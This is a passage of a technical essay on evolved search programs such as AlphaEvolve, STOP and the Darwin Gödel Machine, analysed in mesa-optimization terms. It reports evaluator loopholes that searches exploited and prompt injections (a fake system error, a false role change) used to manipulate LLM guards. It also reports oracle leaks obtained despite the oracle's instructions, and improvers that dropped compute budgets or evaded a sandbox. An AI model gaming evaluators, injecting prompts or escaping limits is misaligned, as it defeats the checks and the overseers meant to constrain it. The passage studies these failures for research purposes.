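where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the axes of two cylinders, which is 2 when they touch. This made the optimization faster and more successful. With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve brought the sum down to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours. With eight it got stuck at 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible. In this case people put the smooth quantity into the evaluator, so the outer search did not have to invent one.

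Selection is much less likely to favor a proxy when the evaluator's score is smooth and takes little compute. When the task is to spread electrons over a sphere, for example, the score is the electrical energy of the arrangement, which a program can minimize directly. Georgiev and colleagues often let evolved programs call the scoring function many times during a run. In those programs, the inner objective can be identical to the evaluator's score.

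### Exact checks

A proxy does little harm if the inner search's result gets an exact check before it is used. A program with a bad proxy wastes its run and gets a low score, and the outer search drops it. For example, the kissing-number problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues minimized a loss that penalized each pair of spheres by how much they overlapped. Computer arithmetic rarely brings this loss to exactly zero, but once it was below about $10^{-20}$, a mathematical argument could show that a true solution lay nearby. The validity of AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, therefore does not depend on how well the loss measures it.

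Penalties still need care. To pack copies of a shape into a larger copy, AlphaEvolve had to minimize the container's size plus a penalty for overlaps. If the penalty were too weak, a program could improve its score by letting the shapes overlap slightly in a smaller container. Georgiev and colleagues chose a penalty strong enough that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap.

An exact check protects only the outputs it is applied to. Anyone who later runs the program without the check relies on the inner objective alone.

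### Searches that exploit the evaluator

The problem is worse when the evaluator itself has gaps. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *inner alignment* problem, matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, from the *outer alignment* problem, matching the base objective to what the programmers intended. If an inner search's objective exactly matches a faulty evaluator score, the outer alignment problem remains even though the inner one is solved. The search may also make the effects of the fault worse, since it can test millions of candidates and find ones that exploit it.

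Numerical checks are especially prone to accepting wrong answers. Suppose a function has to be nonnegative everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at every one of those points, but it is negative everywhere else. A human mathematician is unlikely to submit such a function by accident, but a search will tend towards something similar if going negative between the test points improves the score.

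Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. They name discretized checks of conditions such as positivity as one source. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of older tools that optimize a given score function, and on that view the loopholes are unsurprising.

In the failed first attempt that led to search mode, for example, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that the integration method handled badly, so they received impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked on related problems.

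A second case involved a mistake in the geometry. The problem asks for the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph with a given share of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize.

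The true curve of minimum triangle density bulges upwards between certain points. At an edge density of 1/2, a graph can have no triangles, and at 2/3 the minimum triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between, at about 0.583, the straight line joining these points is at 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The line therefore passes through a region where no graph exists. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and got an area smaller than the theoretical optimum.

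Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by using the facts that the true curve never falls as edge density rises and that its slope never exceeds 3. The true curve therefore cannot lie above a horizontal line drawn to the left of any point, or above a line of slope 3 drawn to its right. With only the two points above, the new score would use 0.222 at the halfway density, which is a weak but valid bound. The score can only be improved by finding more and better graphs, and with it AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

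On other problems they built in precautions:

| Problem | Possible loophole | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders that all touch | Nearly parallel cylinders, for which numerical errors matter most | Every contact must lie inside a cube of side 100 |
| Polygons whose vertices each have four others at the same distance | Vertices very close together or very far apart | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
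| Point sets with no large convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on a line | Score of minus infinity |
| Points that lie on many lines | Rounding errors in deciding whether a point is on a line | Integer points and lines with rational slopes |

These precautions have drawbacks. The last rule excludes errors, but it also excludes arrangements of points and lines that cannot exist on an integer grid. Exact arithmetic is also slow. For one problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier, which used ordinary floating-point numbers and could be exploited, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For polynomials that should stay nearly constant in size around a circle, they sampled only a few points during evolution and checked the finished polynomials on a finer grid. That makes an exploit less likely to survive, but one could still go undetected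 between the grid points. A rigorous check also usually gives a solution a score that is probably too low. They estimate the volume of their best three-dimensional "sofa", a shape that has to fit around two corners of a corridor, at 1.84, but could guarantee only 1.81.

These cases are better evidence about evaluators with loopholes than about inner search. The integration exploit happened before search mode existed, and in the triangle case the loophole could have been found either by the language model as it wrote the code or by a numerical search inside that code. If a language model writes a function designed to fool an integration routine, a reviewer can see the trick in the source. But if an inner search finds the same function, the source may contain only an ordinary loop that keeps whatever scores highest, and the reviewer would have to examine the output to see the trick.

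### Recovering search from neural networks

Researchers who want to know what a neural network searches for have to start much further back, by showing that it searches at all. Several did so in 2025 with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. The work had three stages:

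1. The researchers trained probes, simple models that read a concept from the network's internal activity, to look for concepts that a planner would need.
2. They used the probes to follow how plans formed inside the network.
3. They altered the plans in the network's internal activity and checked that its moves changed accordingly.

The plans appeared in training at about the same time that the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. The algorithm resembled a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel. The paper presents this as the first mechanistic evidence that agents trained this way can learn to plan.

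*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the algorithm of a Sokoban network in more detail and includes an experiment that comes close to editing a program. On a 40 by 40 level, the original network failed because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted certain weights, the plan reached farther and the network solved the level. In source code, a limit on plan length might be a single named number, but here the researchers had to study the network in detail to find out what to change.

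The evidence from chess networks is more mixed. Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a network which picks moves without any external search still looks ahead internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended their analysis to longer sequences of moves and to the alternatives the network considers. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, meaning habits picked up from the training data, can override the look-ahead, so a network may search internally and still choose its move on other grounds. The paper cites both Sokoban studies above as cases where the planning circuits do affect what the network does, and a counterexample from arithmetic, where networks that seemed to carry out an algorithm were relying on a collection of heuristics.

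A probe may show that a network's plan is to push a box to the left without showing the objective that makes this plan better than another. It would not distinguish an objective about the button from one about the lamp if both led to the same plan.

### Where reading the code is not enough

Evolved programs are much easier to inspect than networks, but the matrix-multiplication program shows several ways in which a reader can go wrong.

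The loss function $L_t$ shows only part of how the program discourages large weights. It penalizes them through the term $bV$, but the optimizer, AdamW, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After each step, another function compresses any real or imaginary part that exceeds a threshold, keeping only a tenth of the excess. The threshold rises and falls every 2,000 steps, and its lowest value is between 0 and 0.5. When the threshold is 0.5, this function reduces a weight of exactly 1, which the evaluator would accept, to 0.55 in a single step.

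Comments and names can also mislead. The code adds what one comment calls "gradient noise" to the weights, after the gradient step. Another comment describes a "hallucination loss" that encourages exploration by replacing weights at random. The program replaces the weights after computing $\hat{T}$, so the replaced values affect only $D$ and $V$, not the reconstruction error. The penalty on a replaced value no longer depends on the original weight, so despite its name, the "hallucination loss" in practice switches off both penalties for a random selection of weights, up to 20 percent of them on average.

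According to its comment, the discretization loss encourages entries that are integers or multiples of 1/2, but the code departs from this in two ways. For a complex weight, the half-integer part uses only the smaller of two gaps, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. The weight $0.5 + 0.2i$ therefore counts as a perfect half-integer, although its imaginary part is not a multiple of 1/2. The other part of $D$ measures the distance to integers alone, so a weight of exactly 1/2 receives the largest penalty possible for a real number. As a result, the inner objective favours whole numbers over halves, although the comment implies that it treats them alike, as the evaluator does.

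This doesn't make the recipes wrong, because the evaluator checks them after rounding. But it means selection doesn't favor accurate comments. The language model reads the comments when it proposes the next edit, so a misleading one could affect the run.

When Georgiev and colleagues used search mode to look for points spread as far apart as possible on a sphere, the programs often handled several small cases separately and then ran a general optimization procedure. The code could become long and hard to understand when the programs had plenty of time to search. Hinting at shorter code in the prompt or reducing the time limit helped somewhat.

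A program's objective is even harder to read from its source code when the program learns that objective. A program might train a small model to predict the evaluator's score and then search for candidates with high predictions. A reader could easily see in the source that the program compares predictions, but those predictions would depend on fitted numbers, so the reader would again have to interpret a network. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which people write the search algorithm and train a model to predict the base objective. They think this design avoids some causes of pseudo-alignment because training directly rewards accurate predictions. But many different models can fit the training data equally well and give different predictions outside it.

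For such cases they mention a test from earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues, who plotted a learned reward against the true reward for the same behaviour. If one rises whenever the other does, the two objectives rank the behaviour in the same order. The test would suit evolved programs well, since a few extra lines of code could record both the inner objective and the evaluator score for every candidate. For the matrix program, the plot would show long stretches where the loss falls and the score stays the same. The plot could cover only candidates the program had produced, and a longer run or a new input may produce quite different ones.

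## Running an evolved search with more compute or on new inputs

An outer search scores every program on a fixed set of inputs with a fixed amount of compute, called the evaluation budget. People who later use the winning program may run it on different inputs and with a different amount of compute, called the deployment budget. Extra compute does not change the output of a program that returns a stored answer or evaluates a formula, but if the program runs its own search, extra compute can improve the results, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

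### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term *anytime algorithm* while studying robots that must react at short notice. In their example, a robot sorts objects that arrive irregularly on a conveyor belt. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer is useless once the object reaches the end of the belt. An anytime algorithm suits this task because it returns some answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve in a regular way with time. Hill-climbing that saves its best candidate is an example of an anytime algorithm.

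An algorithm's *performance profile* is the curve that gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of running time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes:

| Shape | Value after running time $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Zero until some time $\tau$, then constant | A solver that outputs its packing only at the end |
| Linear | $\lambda t$, without limit | Rare, since quality usually has a maximum |
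| Linear up to a limit | $\lambda t$ until time $\tau$, then constant | The chance of having found the best item in a finite list by trying the items in random order |
| Diminishing returns | Rises, but never more steeply than before | The chance of success over repeated random restarts |

They used these curves to divide a robot's time between tasks. With diminishing returns, the robot should always work on the task whose curve is currently steepest. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to manage systems that combine several anytime algorithms, in fields where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the cost.

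An outer search normally records only each program's score at the evaluation budget, not how fast that score was changing as compute increased.

### Selection at one point on the curve

In an invented example, program A scores 0.90 after 100 seconds and levels off at 0.91. Program B scores 0.85 after 100 seconds and gains 0.06 each time its running time grows tenfold, so it overtakes A in runs longer than 1,000 seconds.

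| Running time | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 seconds | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With an evaluation budget of 100 seconds, selection favours A. Someone who then runs A for 10,000 seconds gains only 0.01 and never learns that B would have reached 0.97. The loss can grow over generations, because later programs will mostly descend from A and inherit its method. A is still the right choice for a user who has only 100 seconds. The mismatch matters less in AlphaEvolve's search mode, where people usually want the construction that a program finds rather than the program itself.

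The ranking of real optimizers depends on the budget too. *Adaptive Multi Mode* (2026) tests an optimizer that chooses between methods according to its budget and quick probes of the problem. On a standard set of 24 test functions, the optimizer beat the established IPOP-CMA-ES at budgets from 20 to 600 evaluations per dimension. On a second set of functions, the two performed about equally at 2,000 evaluations per dimension.

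Language models adjust their choice of optimizer to the budget if the prompt mentions it. In *BBOWP-Bench* (2026), models had to choose an optimizer for problems described in words, with either 100 or 10,000 evaluations allowed. They favoured population-based evolutionary methods for the larger budget. Naming the deployment budget in the prompt might therefore lead a model to propose more programs like B, but selection at 100 seconds would still tend to remove them.

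Some evaluators score an optimizer's progress throughout a run. *LLaMEA* (2024), a system that evolves general-purpose optimizers, gives each one 10,000 evaluations per run. It measures how close the best value so far is to the optimum on a logarithmic scale, and averages this over the entire run. An optimizer that gets close early therefore scores higher than one that gets equally close only at the end.

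Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design*, explain why a final score may not be enough. They show three solvers for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of points. After ten seconds all three have reached similar results, but one got there much sooner. To separate such solvers, they define

$$\text{tLDR}(T) = \frac{2}{T}\big(\ell(0) - J(T)\big).$$

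Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the gap between the best solution so far and the best known one, $T$ is the time limit, and $J(T)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the run. Suppose two solvers start with a gap of 100 percent and end with 1 percent after ten seconds. If one makes the whole improvement at the one-second mark and the other at the nine-second mark, their tLDRs are 0.83 and 0.09. When the language model changes the search method, solvers are still compared by final gap first, and by tLDR only when a new solver's gap is about the same as its parent's.

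Scoring the whole curve does not solve the problem with A and B, because the curve still ends at the evaluation budget. If A is ahead from the start, a whole-curve score may give it an even larger advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that early convergence often indicates room for further improvement. This is plausible, but A would be an exception. The only reliable check is to run some programs for longer. Running the ten best for 10,000 seconds each would take as much compute as 1,000 ordinary evaluations of 100 seconds.

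### Fixed counts, schedules and restarts

A few lines of code often determine whether an evolved program can use a larger budget. Many programs stop after a fixed number of steps. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded one such program, which came from the edit that traded restarts for longer annealing runs. It stops after 25 runs of 280,000 steps each, so a longer time limit would change nothing.

Raising the number of steps would not help much by itself. The temperature starts at 0.12 and is multiplied by 0.99993 at each step, so it falls to about $4 \times 10^{-10}$ by the end of a run. If each run were ten times as long, the additional 2.5 million steps would be plain hill-climbing near a local optimum. Stretching the cooling schedule over the longer run would require a factor of about 0.999993. The language model made a similar adjustment when it lengthened the runs, changing the factor from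 0.99992 to 0.99993 and citing the extra steps in a code comment as the reason.

Additional restarts are an easier way to use more compute. If each restart had a 2 percent chance of finding an excellent arrangement, 25 restarts would find one about 40 percent of the time and 250 restarts about 99 percent. This works only if the starting points vary enough for some to lead to a good solution. Resetting the annealing temperature has a similar benefit. The circle-packing solver that Lange and colleagues evolved resets its temperature whenever it stalls, so it would keep exploring if someone raised its limit on annealing steps.

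Other programs base their cooling schedule on elapsed time. If the program takes its time limit as an input, a longer limit makes it cool more slowly, which usually helps. Such a program is called a *contract algorithm* because its running time must be fixed in advance. If a user stops it a tenth of the way through, the temperature is still high and the search has hardly begun to refine its solutions.

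A standard way around this is to run the program with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keep the best result. Whenever the user stops, the longest completed run will have had at least about a quarter of the total time.

Wang and colleagues evolve the schedule separately from the search method. Their system first shortens or removes phases that contribute little, as long as the final gap stays about the same, and then looks for a better use of the time saved. They report that the whole method makes their solvers more than four times as efficient. But the resulting phase lengths and stopping rules suit the evaluation budget and may be wrong for a much longer run.

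### A hexagon packer with fifteen times the compute

*ImprovEvolve* gives the clearest example of an evolved search that benefited from more compute. The task is to fit $n$ equal hexagons into the smallest hexagon that can hold them. The language model wrote three functions, which create a starting packing, improve a packing and disturb it at random. People wrote the loop that calls them. In each round, the loop applies a series of disturbances, from very large to very small, improves the packing after each one and keeps the result only if it is at least as good as the best so far.

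Because the loop takes its budget as a set of parameters, the researchers could enlarge it without editing the evolved code:

| Setting | During evolution | In the final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hexagons | 11 | 11 to 24 |
| Starting packings | 10 | 100 |
| Rounds | 15 | 100 |
| Disturbances per round | 11 | 25 |
| Calls to the improvement function | 175 | 2,600 |

The final runs set new records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without any further evolution. A rival program, which had evolved as a single piece of code for 11 hexagons, produced overlapping hexagons when the researchers tried it on larger numbers. The separate loop probably helped, because each round restarts with large disturbances and the search never cools permanently. But the final runs changed both the compute budget and the number of hexagons, so they do not show how much the extra compute contributed.

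Even with more compute and 2,600 calls to its evolved improvement function, the program fell short of the best known packings for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. Limits inside that function were restricting the results. A human expert then replaced the function's optimizer with SLSQP, softened the initial penalties for overlaps, loosened the bounds on the variables and raised the iteration limit. With these changes, the program matched or beat the earlier results in all three cases. For 23 hexagons, the side of the container shrank from 5.4848 to 5.4000, below the previous best of about 5.413.

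Other studies give less direct evidence about budgets. In *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search* (2026), a language model evolved scoring rules for the pathfinding algorithm A\* under a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The paper then compared the best rules with human-designed ones under a 600-second limit. Of 30 new problems, the evolved rules solved some that a method guaranteed to find optimal solutions did not finish.

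*A2DEPT* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for planning delivery routes, and reports reruns of it with six time limits. Its score rose only from 0.905 at 30 seconds to 0.925 at 300 seconds, and a rival system's rose from 0.792 to 0.823. These figures measure the effect of more time when the evaluation budget grows with it. Neither study ranks the same programs at both a short and a long limit, which would be needed to find out how often selection discards a program like B.

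### When more search gives worse answers

A search that saves its best candidate can never get worse on its inner objective as it runs longer, but its evaluator score can still fall if the evaluator uses a different objective.

Suppose a circle-packing program allows overlaps of up to a millionth of the square's side, while the evaluator allows none. After 100 seconds, the program's circles still have gaps of about a ten-thousandth of the side between them, so the packing is valid and scores well. After 10,000 seconds, the program has closed the gaps and enlarged the circles until they overlap by the full millionth. This packing is better by the program's inner objective, but the evaluator rejects it.

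In mesa-optimization terms, this program was *suboptimality aligned*. It did well during selection only because its search was too weak to reach candidates that its objective and the evaluator score differently. The usual example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. An evolved program can begin to fail without learning anything. Its search may be weak only because its running time is short, and a user can lengthen that by changing one number.

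The risk can grow quickly as the search tests more candidates. If one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the inner objective and beats every genuine solution, a program that tests 10,000 random candidates during evolution has about a 1 percent chance of finding one, so the flaw would rarely show up. With a million candidates the chance rises to 63 percent, and with ten million the program is almost certain to find one.

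This remains mostly a theoretical concern for the programs in these studies. The long runs in *ImprovEvolve* produced records, and its loop compares packings by the same fitness function that the evaluator uses, so the loop's scores are less likely to differ from the evaluator's. The researchers did see a different problem in long runs, where even a reliable optimizer occasionally diverges after an unlucky disturbance. During evolution they discarded any program whose improvement function returned an invalid packing, but they relaxed this rule for the final runs.

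When the inner objective is only a proxy, a user can reduce the risk by saving candidates throughout the run and checking all of them exactly, because an earlier candidate may pass even if the last one fails.

### Inputs that played no part in selection

Extra time also does little for a search that is too specialized for its new task. For example, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* reports that an AlphaEvolve program's success on one Ramsey number does not seem to carry over to others, even in reasonably long runs, though the paper gives no running times or success rates.

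The code suggests why. The program for $R(4,14)$, for instance, searches only cyclic graphs. If another Ramsey number requires a graph that is not cyclic, this program will never find it, however long it runs.

A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how the choice of test sizes can lead to selecting the wrong program. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an $n \times n$ grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered. A simple construction uses $2n - 2$ tiles, but the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, rounded up. For $n = 36$, the simple construction uses 70 tiles and the minimum is 45.

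Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every $n$, but they scored its programs only on perfect squares such as 36 and 2,025. It found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When they ran one of these programs on every size, it was optimal for some other values of $n$ and worse for the rest. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for all $n$, and the score did not reward the general one, so asking for a general program in the prompt was not enough.

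Changing the number of variables can also reverse the ranking of evolved optimizers. *LLaMEA-BO* (2025) tested its best programs beyond the problems used in evolution, on 24 standard functions. One program, ATRBO, did best with 5 and 10 variables, and another, TREvol, with 20 and 40. *AdaEva* (2026) compares six ways of running the outer search by the whole-curve scores of the optimizers they produce. In one comparison, the method with the best score on 5 variables came second to last on 20, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. All six scores were lower on 20 variables, but this need not mean that the programs were overspecialized, since problems with more variables are usually harder.

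Wang and colleagues moved evolved travelling-salesman solvers to problems with a different number of points, or with points that were more or less clustered. Both changes made the results significantly worse.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested contest programs from EvoTrace on new inputs. The outer search had selected these programs by their scores on public tests, so the researchers rescored each successive best program on the private tests that AtCoder, the contest organizer, uses for judging. A run overfitted if its public score rose while its private score fell. They report that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, but their breakdown by system suggests that three did, with 3 of 8, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 runs overfitting.

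On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program scored 1,606 rating points higher on the private tests than its initial program, while ShinkaEvolve's scored 1,610 lower. These were the two largest changes on that problem. Six of the nine losses in the results were 69 points or fewer, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Overfitting was easier to predict from the problem than from the system. On one problem, three of the four systems overfitted.

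Some evolved programs are broader. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) evolved scoring rules meant from the start to work across many kinds of planning problem. The rules guide a fixed search through possible plans. The best one solved 368 of 720 test tasks, against 352 for the strongest human-designed rule.

Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that results improved when they evolved a program on a family of related problems, such as placing different numbers of points in different dimensions. For programs meant to work at every size, showing the language model earlier solutions only for small $n$ also helped. They think having less data pushed the model towards more fundamental ideas.

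The alternative is to accept specialization and evolve a new program for each kind of input. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of evolved bin-packing rules, takes it as clear that such rules specialize in the kind of problem used to evolve them. It cites an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. Wang and colleagues' system stores specialized solvers during a single run. When a new group of problems arrives, the system starts from the stored solver that fits it best, which cuts the cost of adapting with a language model by about 90 percent.

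## Evolved programs that call language models

The evolved programs described so far don't use a language model once the outer search has finished, but an evolved program can also prompt one while it runs. The model can write the candidates, so the program can search over questions, plans, software repairs or whole programs, whereas a circle-packing program can only try different coordinates.

The program can also use the model to compare candidates. No formula measures which of two explanations is clearer, but a program can send both to a model and keep the one the model picks. The inner objective is then a sentence in a prompt, and its practical meaning depends on the model, so switching models may change the objective even though the source code stays the same.

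The program can also request code from the language model and run it. The evaluator scores the program on a set of test cases, but on a new input the model may return code that the evaluator never ran.

Programs that call language models take a lot of compute to evolve. If every trial makes its own model calls, search mode loses its compute advantage, and an inner search can try far fewer candidates.

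Georgiev and colleagues tried the idea on two problems they describe as somewhat artificial, a guessing game and a logic puzzle. In both, AlphaEvolve found programs that exploited the weaknesses of a cheap language model.

### Guessing a hidden function

In the game, a program has to identify a hidden function of one variable. Each correct guess earns 1,000 units of play money, and the program can buy information before it guesses:

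| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| The function's value at one point | 1 |
| A simple question to the oracle, a language model that knows the function | 10 |
| Any question to a second model that does not know the function, with the option of running code from its reply | 10 |

The functions range from straight lines to complicated combinations of special functions, and the game ends after five wrong guesses. Requesting information uses few units compared with the reward, so a program loses much more by guessing wrong than by requesting too much. For example, ten values, five questions to the oracle and one request for code use 70 units in total.

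At first, AlphaEvolve produced programs that worked as follows:

1. The program asks the oracle simple questions, such as whether the function is periodic or a polynomial.
2. It buys the function's values at ten points.
3. It sends all of this to the second model and asks for a custom search function that will find the exact formula.
4. It runs the code that comes back and submits the result as its guess.

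The oracle's answers matter because ten values cannot identify a function. Some polynomial passes through any ten points, whatever the true function is.

AlphaEvolve's language model wrote the questions and the request for code during evolution. When the evolved program ran, it only filled in the facts, sent the request to a second model and executed the code it returned. The second model wrote a new search function each time, so it had to decide how the search would compare possible formulas. The evolved program's source code contained the goal as a sentence but no search loop.

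Georgiev and colleagues tested each program on about a hundred hidden functions, to avoid rewarding programs that happened to suit only a few. This took hundreds of calls to the oracle per program, so they could only afford a very cheap model as the oracle. They had instructed it never to reveal the function, but certain wordings got it to restate the formula while answering a harmless question about it. A program that drew out the formula earned the full reward with little work. The best programs eventually specialized in getting the oracle to reveal the function as quickly as possible.

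Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no", and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leaks, but the cheap oracle often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The second model also did not always write good search code. The resulting programs still did better than programs evolved without access to language models, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

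### Three guards who are language models

The logic puzzle has three doors, with $0, $100 and $110 behind them, and three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which. They may ask two yes-or-no questions and then open a door. Georgiev and colleagues invented the puzzle because the language model already seemed to know the solutions to published puzzles.

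An evolved program for this puzzle specifies two questions, which guards to ask, and a rule for picking a door from the answers. Cheap language models played the guards. The evaluator ran each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, which took 72 model calls, and scored it by the average amount won. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes. The program asks a guard whether he would say "yes" if asked whether the $110 is behind Door A. A liar would answer the inner question falsely and then lies about that answer, so his reply is correct. The third guard either tells the truth both times or lies both times, because both questions concern the same door, so his reply is also correct. If the reply is "no", a similar question about Door B shows where the $110 is.

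This strategy should win $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the models playing the guards could not reliably work out the nested question. If a wrong door was equally likely to hide $0 or $100, the program opened the right door in only 55 percent of trials.

AlphaEvolve first reworded the question and then began to manipulate the guards:

| What the program sent to the guard | Average winnings |
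|---|---|
| The nested question | $83 |
| Clearer versions of the nested question | $93 and $94 |
| A plain question presented as a check of facts | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error that required truthful answers | $103 |
| A false announcement that the guard's role no longer applied | $110 |

Each program had only 36 trials, so chance alone could move its average by several dollars. The smaller changes are therefore weak evidence of real differences, but the rise from $83 to $110 is too large to be explained by chance.

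The plan to manipulate the guards came from the outer search's language model. In its reasoning between rounds, it identified the guards' handling of the question as the bottleneck and proposed replacing the logical question with a prompt injection, a text designed to override a model's instructions. The evolved program contained this reasoning only in some code comments. It sent fixed questions and followed a fixed rule without comparing alternatives, so it was not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

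The winning program solves a different problem from the one in the puzzle. If the guards kept perfectly to their roles, the first program would win $110 every time, and the last would do worse because the liar would lie in reply to its direct question. Selection favoured the higher score even though it depended on a flaw in the evaluation, as it did when AlphaEvolve exploited numerical evaluators. Here the flaw was in a language model's behaviour, so replacing the cheap model that plays the guards with a better one could reverse the ranking of the programs.

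### Scaffolds that a fixed agent designs

A scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness, is code that organizes calls to a language model, its tools and its memory into an agent. Because a scaffold is a program, an outer search can evolve it. Ren, Chen and colleagues' (2026) survey of self-improving agents, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separates methods that update the model from methods that update the scaffold, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse.

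Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used a language model, which they call a meta agent, to write new agents. They supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines for basic tasks such as calling a model. The meta agent wrote each agent as a single function that takes a task and returns an answer, much as FunSearch evolves one function inside a skeleton. They gave it an archive of earlier agents with their scores and instructed it to design agents that were interestingly new as well as good.

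One test used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Hu and colleagues required the agents to write the rule as code, which the agents could test through the framework. Since every puzzle has its own rule, an evolved agent writes new programs every time it runs. The outer search scored it on 20 puzzles, and the researchers then tested it on 60 others.

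The best agent was a search program. It had the language model draft several answers, collected criticism, revised the drafts and combined the best ones. Some of the criticism came from further model calls acting as experts who judged qualities such as efficiency and simplicity, so part of the inner objective was written in English. The design combined ideas that first appeared in rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12, though some of these ideas had not scored well at first.

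The evolved agents also beat the hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4 percentage points in mathematics. They kept an advantage on mathematics problems that the search had not used. But the meta agent itself never changed, so it designed better and better agents without using any of their improvements in its own work.

### An improver that rewrites itself

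*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had already made the designer and the design the same program. It evolves an *improver*, a program $I$ that takes a task's scoring function $u$, a first solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a better solution $I(u, s, L)$. The initial improver prompts the model for several new versions of $s$ and returns the one with the highest score.

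The quality of an improver is its average result over a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

An improver is a piece of code, and $\hat{u}$ is a scoring function for such code, so an improver can work on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

The program that one round produces therefore becomes the outer search in the next round.

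GPT-4 proposed many of the methods that also appear in evolved solvers. The most common was beam search, which keeps a list of the best attempts so far and develops each of them further. Others were genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One selected improver kept its three best solutions, sometimes asked the model for more random suggestions, and gave up on a line of work after three rounds without progress. In these searches the language model generates the candidates, whereas a Ramsey program generates them by flipping edges.

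The inner objective is also less fixed. A Ramsey program's energy function is part of its code, but an improver's objective is an input that can change from run to run. Zelikman and colleagues evolved an improver on one task, recovering a hidden rule from noisy strings of bits. Without further evolution, it beat the initial improver on all five other tasks they tried. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on a task of satisfying logical formulas, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on an assignment problem.

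The method's results depended heavily on the language model. Average performance rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5, and only 12 percent of GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 percent.

The experiments also showed that selection can remove limits on an inner search. Each improver had a budget of model calls and evaluations. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the budget, most programs initially kept to it, but those that ignored it scored higher and were selected. Later versions also dropped the written limits, with simplification as the stated reason, and at least one tried to create a new model object with a larger budget. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to avoid a sandbox in 0.42 percent of cases, usually with a comment about efficiency. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

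### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system (DGM) evolves coding agents that edit their own source code. Its initial agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The loop runs as follows:

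1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few children, but any agent can be chosen.
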